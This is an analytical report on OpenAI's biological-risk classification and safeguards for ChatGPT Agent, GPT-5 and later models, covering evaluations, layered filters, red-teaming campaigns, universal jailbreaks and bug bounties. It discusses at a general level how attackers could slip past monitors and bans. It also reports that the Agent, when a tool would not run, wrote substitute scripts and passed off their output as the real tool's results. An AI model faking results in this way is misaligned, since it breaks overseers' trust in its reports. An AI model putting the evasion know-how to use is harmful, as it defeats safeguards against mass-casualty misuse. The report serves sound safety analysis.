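# OpenAI's biological-risk safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

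## What did OpenAI decide in 2025, and on what evidence?

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks on a user's behalf. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology, a label it had never before applied to a release. On 7 August it did the same with GPT-5, or more exactly with gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model inside the GPT-5 system. OpenAI did not think it had proof in either case. It wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and again in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that it had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the High threshold and was taking a precautionary approach. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with a model.)

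High is a capability level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards a release needs. A model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with known biological threats. The same category includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI tests mainly for biology, where it thinks the potential harm is greater.

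The threshold depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other resources already give. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift, but one that can work out why a particular experiment failed might give a good deal, because much of what laboratory scientists know is never written down. Refusals can hide how much help a model is able to give, so OpenAI gives testers a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Its answers show roughly what an outsider could get with a good jailbreak, meaning a prompt or strategy that gets a model to give help it is meant to withhold.

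Before July 2025, OpenAI's biological-risk case for releasing a model was that the model was too weak to help much. When it launched the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the Preparedness results, had found both below High in every category the framework tracks. Jailbreaks matter little if a model cannot help much. OpenAI gave up that argument when it classified ChatGPT Agent as High. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model, so OpenAI now had to argue that training, monitors and account bans would control the risk from a possibly dangerous model. Anthropic had taken the same step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

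In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had already told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

### The tests of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's own tests showed little change from o3. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the helpful-only Agent scored no higher than earlier models, and every model, including the year-old GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions that described a failed experiment and asked for the fix, the Agent scored highest among the models but below 42%, the median score of 19 PhD scientists. On a multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, all the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

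It is hard to judge from numbers like these how much a model would help a novice. Models had been ahead of some human baselines for a year and were still behind others, and a person who can look up the right answer may still fail at the bench. The direct way to measure uplift is to compare how novices do on a task with and without the model. No test on OpenAI's list for the Agent did that. OpenAI also warned that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompting or further training might improve them.

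SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found the clearest evidence of a new capability. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only Agent and found it roughly level with o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. For one test, they chose ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The Agent answered four correctly, compared with o3's average of 1.5 over ten runs.

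OpenAI described this as significantly outperforming o3, and one would expect a model built for web research to do better. But the sample is tiny. If o3 had an independent 15% chance of answering each question correctly, o3 itself would score four or more about one time in twenty. The testers had also chosen questions on which o3 was weak, so a new model had more room to look better than worse.

Other parts of SecureBio's assessment gave mixed results. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the Agent failed too. During two further tests, the Agent's behaviour seemed to change. It began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of working through long chains of searching and reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. In another exercise, it could not get biological design software to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the real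 tool's results. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the Agent were more impressed. They found that it gave better citations than earlier models and could handle several connected parts of a project in one conversation, which they saw as a clearer path to harm.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. It performed about as well as a specialist on questions of knowledge and protocol, but was weaker and less reliable on tasks that required using tools or carrying out several steps. The experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes.

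But the experts expected the largest gains to go to graduate students and to researchers crossing over from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. Someone with only undergraduate biology would still lack practical skill. The Agent also got details wrong, and the experts judged that these errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They worried about a resourceful novice who kept going anyway. This is probably the most informative evidence OpenAI published on the Agent, but it fits the definition of High poorly, because the experts saw substantial uplift mostly for people who are not novices.

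OpenAI gave a reason for the classification that does not depend on any one of these results. It wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. Improvements since then might each look minor, but together they could move a model past the High threshold without any single test showing when it crossed, so a company that waits for a clear jump could wait too long.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media when the Agent came out. He argued that the common objection, that models only repeat what a search engine would find, may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. He acknowledged that OpenAI could not be sure the Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. The argument is about the consequences of two possible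 errors. Unneeded safeguards take engineering time and block some legitimate questions, while leaving out needed ones could, in the worst case, lead to a great many deaths. This argument does not establish whether the Agent was above the threshold.

### GPT-5 and a different reason

Three weeks later the evidence for GPT-5 was, if anything, thinner. SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking and its helpful-only version and judged the latter broadly similar in capability to the helpful-only o3. OpenAI published the scores on SecureBio's question sets, all in percent:

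| Test | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | no baseline |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, and each expert answered a subset tailored to them. The expert score is much lower than the 40% human average in the Agent's virology test because SecureBio had since moved to a harder format, in which a question can have several right answers. Both models score nearly twice as high as the experts, but this doesn't distinguish GPT-5 from o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April.

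OpenAI's in-house tests gave similar results. o3 still scored highest on the questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, and ChatGPT Agent scored highest on the published protocols. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a new test from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and not put online, with three questions on each about what had gone wrong. gpt-5-thinking scored highest on this test, one percentage point ahead of o3.

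So OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5 was a further step up in capability. It wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. It reasoned that if the next update might reach High capability, it is better to have the monitors and enforcement staff working before it arrives. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had instead argued that small gains may already have added up to High capability.

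Both are sensible reasons to switch safeguards on early. Because of the second, though, a High label from August 2025 is weak evidence of what the model could do.

### Why not o3?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, raised the main objection. He argued that o3 was about as capable as the models that OpenAI classified as High, and that OpenAI never explained why o3 fell below the threshold.

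The published results on capability mostly support this. The April decision looks even closer given a score that OpenAI later revised. OpenAI had originally reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access scored 43% on the protocol questions, one point above the median PhD scientist. It lowered the figure in July, after doing more to remove cases where the model could have found the answers online. The corrected figure helps OpenAI's case, but the published figure was still 43% when OpenAI placed o3 below High.

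The remark about the cusp is a partial answer. If capability rises in small steps, the last model below any threshold will be much like the first one above it, and people can always ask why the threshold wasn't set one model earlier. This seems a fair defense of treating the Agent differently from o3, since the Agent did improve on o3 in literature research. It works badly for GPT-5, which testers could barely tell apart from o3. OpenAI labeled GPT-5 High for the sake of readiness, and the same reasoning would have applied to o3 by June at the latest, when OpenAI was already telling reporters what it expected of o3's successors. Barak argued that uncertainty made it irresponsible to release the Agent without strong safeguards. If so, it is not obvious why o3, which was nearly as capable, needed less protection in April.

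How much this mattered in practice depends on the safeguards o3 already had. *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, from the digital-policy project CADE, reports that o3 and o4-mini launched with a monitor, a reasoning model that looked for dangerous biological and chemical prompts and told the main model to withhold advice. OpenAI's testers had spent 1,000 hours collecting unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor blocked 98.7% of the risky prompts. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it already had biology monitors running on every product that used its frontier models, backed by automated review and, where needed, human review.

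That weakens the objection somewhat. People using o3 in the spring of 2025 already faced a filter of the same general kind as those using the Agent in July. But the framework requires sufficient safeguards only once a model is classified as High, so OpenAI did not have to show that o3's filter was good enough. The 98.7% figure would not have been enough to show this because, as CADE noted, the simulation left out users who reword a blocked question and try again. OpenAI intended human monitoring to cover that gap. The complaint about the missing explanation still stands. OpenAI warned in February, when it launched its deep research tool, and again in April, when it launched o3, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But the scores it published do not show why o3 was classified below High.

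### The classification in late 2026

OpenAI has kept later flagship models in the High category and now states the classification more firmly. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" its models as High in biology, as it had a year before. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, it wrote that it had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet the High threshold, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That statement has no caveat about definitive evidence.

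Scores have since risen considerably. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reported that Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. That figure excludes any questions the model refused, so it is only roughly comparable with GPT-5's 41.4%. SecureBio saw no distinct jump from Astra's immediate predecessors, as one would expect if the gains come in small steps.

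OpenAI now also tests for the level above High, called Critical, using a model's ability to do original biological design and prediction as a proxy. There is now uncertainty about Critical, as there was about High in 2025. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional pass marks on several new tests, and it admitted that the marks were difficult to choose. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting protein function, below the mark of 0.60, and also fell short on the other new tests described in the card. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards. Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reproduces their verdict that the model is weak at this and struggles to combine known concepts into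 anything novel. Mowshowitz also doubts that the GPT-6.2 models belong at Critical in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't".

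## How do the safeguards work, and why did OpenAI call them sufficient?

OpenAI designed its safeguards around a threat model, an account of who might use its products to cause severe harm and what they would have to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. With outside experts in biosecurity and virology, OpenAI mapped the stages of turning a known respiratory virus into a weapon. It then looked for critical steps, where failure would stop or badly delay the attempt and where AI could help a great deal. The threat model covers novices making and using known threats, the danger that defines the High threshold. It also covers experts doing the same with a model's help, because OpenAI's advisers thought this worrying too.

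Most of OpenAI's argument rests on the conclusion from this exercise that a single bad answer would not be enough, and a misuser would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats this as good news because it gives a company time to notice and intervene.

OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all dangerous questions in a domain, because a person who has one can keep asking questions. Someone who needs a new jailbreak for each question will often fail and leave evidence of the attempts.

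### What counts as dangerous

OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories, which it uses to train its models, run its filters and pick out accounts for review. Biological weaponization is help that has almost no legitimate use, such as advice on evading the screening of DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology is any help that would meaningfully advance someone's work on designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. This can include vaccine research. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to do the laboratory work.

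| Category | Ordinary user | Vetted researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | refusal | refusal |
| High-risk dual use | overview without actionable detail | detailed answer |
| Low-risk dual use | general explanation | general explanation |

The last column describes trusted access, OpenAI's plan for cases where the ordinary rules obstruct scientists' legitimate work. OpenAI considers an organization's biosafety, security and intended use of the model before admitting it. OpenAI was still building the program when it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. By June 2026, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was offering a dedicated biology model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

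### One request through the layers

A user who asks why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing could work in a vaccine laboratory or be planning an attack, and the wording of the question may not reveal which.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For GPT-5 it added a method called safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Earlier training taught models to either answer a prompt or refuse it, which made their responses depend too much on the user's phrasing. In an example from the paper, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a firework material but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

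Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. The model first learns from examples in which it answers fully, gives only high-level guidance, or refuses and suggests something safer. Then, during reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete set of dangerous instructions has a safety score *s* of 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it gets a small reward. A general account of why such experiments fail might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.6, and training pushes the model toward answers like that.

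It is less clear that the method makes a model safer in biology. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. An automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On the biology prompts, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. It was about as likely as the other model to give an unsafe answer, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. So the method probably helps legitimate users most, and some of GPT-5's safety advantage over o3 may come from other differences between the two models.

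OpenAI measured how often training alone produced a safe answer on two hard test sets. One contains prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs who were trying to extract forbidden material. The other is a selection of borderline and high-risk prompts that resemble real traffic. OpenAI used both sets again for GPT-5. The scores are percentages of safe answers:

| Test set | o4-mini | o3 | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 (thinking) |
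|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' prompts | 77.9 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| Prompts resembling real traffic | 90.5 | 89.9 | 96.9 | 95.7 |

The red teamers wrote their prompts while attacking ChatGPT Agent, so the first row may make GPT-5 look slightly safer than it is. Even so, GPT-5 answered about one in thirteen of those prompts unsafely, and the Agent about one in eight. OpenAI relies on the other layers to catch these answers.

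A two-stage filter covers all traffic for both products, including the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The topical classifier, a fast model, checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to the reasoning monitor, which classifies the response under the taxonomy and determines whether the user may see it. In the example, the classifier should flag the question as biology, and the monitor should then allow a general overview but block specific troubleshooting steps.

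OpenAI reports each filter's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant. On content resembling normal traffic, the classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. Its false alarms matter little because the monitor then checks what the classifier flags.

The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples (its recall), and 64.7% of what it flagged was actually dangerous (its precision). OpenAI had made this test difficult by filling it with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and with cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the monitor probably does better on plainly dangerous requests. OpenAI says it chose to favor recall, knowing that the filters would sometimes block safe uses.

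OpenAI did not retest either filter for GPT-5. It reused the models from ChatGPT Agent and reprinted their scores. That seems fine for the classifier, since telling biology from other subjects is much the same task whichever model is answering. It is less reassuring for the monitor, which has to judge the answers themselves. Safe-completion training encourages GPT-5 to say as much as the policy allows, which could produce more of the borderline answers that are hardest to judge. Outside experts also attacked GPT-5 with a monitor running, so OpenAI had some evidence beyond the old scores.

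OpenAI still used system-level filters as part of its defenses in mid-2026. It switched them off for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) so that the testers could see what the model could do.

Beyond blocking answers, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, decide whether to ban an account, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process works from end to end, but the test was easy because red teamers try to extract as much as they can in a short time, while the person in OpenAI's threat model may spread questions over months.

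The last layer is finding and fixing new jailbreaks, which OpenAI looks for on social media, in its own traffic and through a bug bounty. A team checks that it can reproduce each one and that the filters missed it, then patches the automated systems or recommends retraining the model.

### What the API added

GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High that it also offered through its API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products. This made bans harder to apply, because thousands of people might reach GPT-5 through one developer's account, and OpenAI may not be able to tell whether the developer or a customer is asking a dangerous question.

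OpenAI responded by adding a field, safety_identifier, that lets developers label requests by end user. OpenAI can then ban one user without cutting off the whole product. It can also hold back a flagged user's answers until the monitor has checked them. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model is still writing and interrupt it. The field was optional at first, but if OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biology, it would recommend that the developer use the field and might revoke access if the developer declined.

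A label like this helps when the developer is honest, but a malicious developer could invent a new "user" for every few questions. OpenAI said it also looks for signs that developers are evading the safeguards, and that it may require payment or identity details before giving access. Some business customers have agreements that prevent OpenAI from storing their outputs, but OpenAI still screens those outputs for dangerous biology.

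### How the numbers combine

A rough calculation shows what several imperfect layers can do together. ChatGPT Agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts. To stop such an answer, the classifier has to recognize it as biology and the monitor has to recognize it as dangerous. If all the layers fail independently, the share of hard prompts that get through is

12.1% × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%.

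With GPT-5's failure rate of 7.9%, the result is about 1.5%.

At a success rate of 2.4% per hard prompt, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one dangerous answer after about 29 prompts. Under the threat model, however, a misuser needs many answers. Getting 20 would take about 850 prompts on average, and the filters would block about 80 other unsafe answers. Each block would give OpenAI a reason to look at the account. With a universal jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, 20 prompts might be enough, and the filters might block nothing.

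The calculation is only an illustration. Its three rates do not describe the same content, because OpenAI tested training on red-team prompts, the classifier on ordinary traffic and the monitor on a separate collection of difficult cases. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. An attacker looks for inputs that get past all the layers, and a disguise that makes a request look innocent to the main model may also work on the monitor. The true rate could be well below 2.4% for an unskilled user and close to 100% for someone who has found the right disguise.

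### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards on. After a trial run with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety, a contractor recruited people trained in science or engineering but not biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to the Agent. Each then took two 60-minute quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions about making a biological weapon. They took one with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other with the Agent as well.

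On the quiz about a plant toxin, the 38 people without the Agent averaged 44.7% and the 48 with it averaged 50.5%. On the anthrax quiz, the 48 people without the Agent averaged 37.8% and the 33 with it averaged 36.9%.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a difference between two averages equal to 0.6 times the typical spread of individual scores (a Cohen's *d* of 0.6). It tested whether the effect was larger than this and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the study is evidence against a large effect.

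The study does not rule out smaller gains, since OpenAI's published margins of error are compatible with increases of up to about 15 percentage points on the toxin quiz and 11 on the anthrax quiz. Because participants used the product with its safeguards on, the study also provides little evidence about the model without them. The safeguards may have blocked the useful answers, or the model may have had little to add in an hour.

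The study's one-hour quiz is a poor test of whether users could collect dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions, yet OpenAI relied on the study to dismiss that risk.

The later study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices much more time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, and access to several models at once. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% with only the internet to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Of the novices with access, 89.6% gave no sign of having had trouble with safeguards.

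The study by Zhang and colleagues does not directly contradict OpenAI's result. Its participants worked only on computers and used o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, but not ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. They answered benchmark questions, some of them harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a helpful answer did not necessarily mean that a safeguard had failed. But the study makes it hard to treat an hour with one model as a good guide to what a persistent novice could learn.

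### The argument for sufficiency

Under its framework, OpenAI can justify releasing a High model by showing, for each plausible route to severe harm, that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. For the general public, it relied on the first two arguments. It claimed that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", and that if dangerous help did get through, it would detect the misuse and respond before severe harm occurred.

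The first claim is stronger than the evidence, and OpenAI acknowledged elsewhere in the document that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people seeking dangerous content might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and patch them.

OpenAI listed other remaining risks. Experts disagree about where dual-use research becomes dangerous, so the policy may allow some content it should not, though OpenAI thought it was more likely to be too strict. Users of ChatGPT Agent might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the model's reasoning before the filters blocked the final answer, but OpenAI doubted it would be detailed enough to help them. Trusted access depends on the vetted organizations keeping their own controls in place.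 In the API, it can be hard to tell whether a malicious user is the developer or one of the developer's customers.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought the shakiest assumption was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. OpenAI's argument depends on this assumption, because the long timescale protects OpenAI only if a misuser keeps failing or getting noticed. With a jailbreak that gets past the monitor, a misuser may do neither. Patching helps most with jailbreaks that people publish or report, and someone planning an attack has good reason to keep one secret. OpenAI does search its own traffic for jailbreaks, but those its monitors miss are also harder to find in that search.

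OpenAI's best reply is that an attacker has to develop the jailbreak first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked the safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports the institute's view that, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A malicious user would probably have drawn attention and eventually been banned. This is a judgment that the testing could not check, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for it.

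Stein-Perlman also doubted that bans would work, because a banned user can open another account. If so, an attacker could develop a jailbreak on disposable accounts and then use it from a clean one. OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders, including people who use several accounts, but it has not described those measures or said how well they work.

After GPT-5's release, AI Lab Watch gave a milder overall verdict in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. It found "decent evidence" that OpenAI's safeguards were fairly robust, but not a complete case that the system was safe. The framework suggests measuring how many accounts red teamers can create without detection, and with what resources, which would help settle the dispute over bans. OpenAI reported no such test for ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

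## What happened when experts tried to break the safeguards?

OpenAI's case for release depended on universal jailbreaks being hard to find. Before each launch it ran red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. The testers were the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and biologists whom OpenAI recruited. OpenAI published the results for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and those for GPT-5 in its August system card.

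| Testers | Target and access | Effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety specialists | ChatGPT Agent, pre-release web version | hours not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks | three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | o3, then early ChatGPT Agent, with inside information | four rounds | seven universal attacks |
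| 19 biology specialists | GPT-5 through the API | about 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three with actionable content |
| Gray Swan's participants | GPT-5 through a contest platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours over one week | no full bypass with good answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5, with inside information | hours not published | one attack past every layer |

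### ChatGPT Agent

The 16 specialists had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had attacked OpenAI's reasoning models before. Early versions of the filters were running while they worked. Each tester chose a scoring sheet based on the threat model and tried to get the Agent to supply as much of the listed content as possible. They submitted 110 sets of conversations as unsafe and another 69 as safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the Agent had been too cautious about harmless biology.

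Sixteen of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds. OpenAI wrote that before release it either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many fell into each group, and the result would be much worse if most were real failures of the safeguards.

FAR.AI found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker get past some of the layers but not all of them. It judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. But it warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still preferred this design to one that checks only the final answer, because the reasoning can show what the model is trying to do.

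The UK institute's attacks were the most successful. It began with o3 and an older set of filters, and over four rounds of attack and repair it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing. The evidence at launch was therefore that seven known attacks no longer worked, which is less reassuring than if the institute had attacked the final version and found no new ones.

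### GPT-5

To test GPT-5, OpenAI first asked biology PhD holders and students to compare it with o3. They judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In another campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the highest marks they could on ten scoring sheets about biological weapons. The two models' scores were similar, though o3's answers often revealed slightly more. Both results suggest that GPT-5 is a modest safety improvement over o3.

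The 19 specialists who attacked GPT-5 through the API shared their discoveries in a group chat and built on one another's work. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of expert work. Most of the reports contained some forbidden material, but OpenAI judged that only three, or about one for every 127 hours, contained specific, actionable information useful for developing weapons. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three, but did not explain why a prototype of the monitor that was running during the campaign had not blocked them.

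Gray Swan's participants succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts. This average could be misleading because the 277 successes came from only six kinds of jailbreak. Someone who has found a working method can reuse it and may succeed far more than 1% of the time.

OpenAI checked ten examples of each kind and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors, so the monitor missed nothing in the sample. Even if the 58 had been a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

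OpenAI also ran these checks on attacks that people had already finished, working out whether the monitor would have stopped them. An attacker who is blocked by the monitor can keep changing the attack until it gets through. However, Gray Swan's participants were blocked about once every four messages. If each attempt took at least one message, they triggered 25 or more blocks for every success, which supports OpenAI's claim that a persistent attacker leaves a trail.

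FAR.AI attacked the system as a whole. It found a possible route past all the monitoring, but it made the model's answers much worse. It also found a general technique that got past some of the layers and would have let it extract some information, though OpenAI expected this to trigger enforcement. OpenAI was still working on some of FAR.AI's findings at launch. It wrote that its discussion of remaining risks covered any findings it had not addressed, but that discussion includes only broad problems, such as gray areas in the policy, so outsiders cannot tell from it which weaknesses were unresolved.

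The UK institute found several attacks that overcame GPT-5's own refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the resulting content from all but one of these attacks. That one evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card on release day.

For this attack, the filters had failed, and OpenAI was relying on flags and bans to stop anyone who tried to develop it.

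### The effect of inside access

In September 2025, OpenAI described its collaboration with the UK institute in more detail. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave the institute access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's reasoning. It also turned off some safeguards, including account bans, so that the testers could study the others separately.

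Some of the reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others concerned configuration mistakes that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. The institute found these gaps by testing the whole product. OpenAI's accuracy scores for its filters could not have revealed them, because those scores measure only how a filter handles the content that reaches it.

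The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. It could still find universal attacks, but doing so took more effort and triggered many flags. OpenAI did not publish how many hours a late attack took or how many flags it triggered, and did not report in September whether it had blocked the attack that still worked in August.

The institute's results are hard to apply to real attackers. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why an attempt failed, which an outsider would have to guess, so the tests probably overstate how quickly an outsider would succeed. But a real attacker has no deadline and can wait for an update that introduces a new mistake.

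It is also unclear how many hours went into testing the biological safeguards. In September OpenAI cited more than 5,000 hours of work on them. In August it had given what appears to be the same figure for all of GPT-5's red teaming, including campaigns on violent attacks and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The biology hours itemized in the GPT-5 card add up to about 460, not counting Gray Swan's participants or the UK institute.

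A year later, OpenAI was more explicit about the limits of its safeguards. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, it wrote that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

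The institute's cybersecurity finding is some reason for caution about biology too, because OpenAI uses a common monitor design for both, but it is only indirect evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, the system caught 94.8% of the hard biology cases, against 80.6% in cybersecurity, and OpenAI reported no comparable finding by the institute in biology.

### The bio bug bounty

Attackers can keep trying to break a product's safeguards after pre-launch red teaming ends, so OpenAI set up a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The first round opened on the day ChatGPT Agent came out. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the company would pay $25,000 to the first entrant to find one prompt that got the Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. It would pay $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with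 several different prompts, and might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

OpenAI called the program public, but people could take part only if OpenAI invited them or accepted their application, which included a 150-word plan. Every participant had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in September, kept the prizes and the ten questions but also required the prompt to work "without prompting moderation". This made the contest harder and more realistic, since a real attacker would need to avoid a ban.

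In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a wider Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI reserves biological ones for private campaigns. It does reward people who find ways to evade account bans, which Zach Stein-Perlman doubted would keep anyone out. Outsiders would need to see the results to know whether he was right.

The next biological round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April. It covered GPT-5.5 only inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and had five questions instead of ten. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI no longer offered the $10,000 prize for using several prompts.

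On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models, keeping the non-disclosure agreement. It raised the prize for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, including for GPT-5.5, which remained open to testing until 27 July.

### No published results

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a winner, a payout or the number of entrants for any round of the bounty. The GPT-5.5 system card describes the bounty's purpose in almost the same words OpenAI used in July 2025 and gives no results from the earlier rounds.

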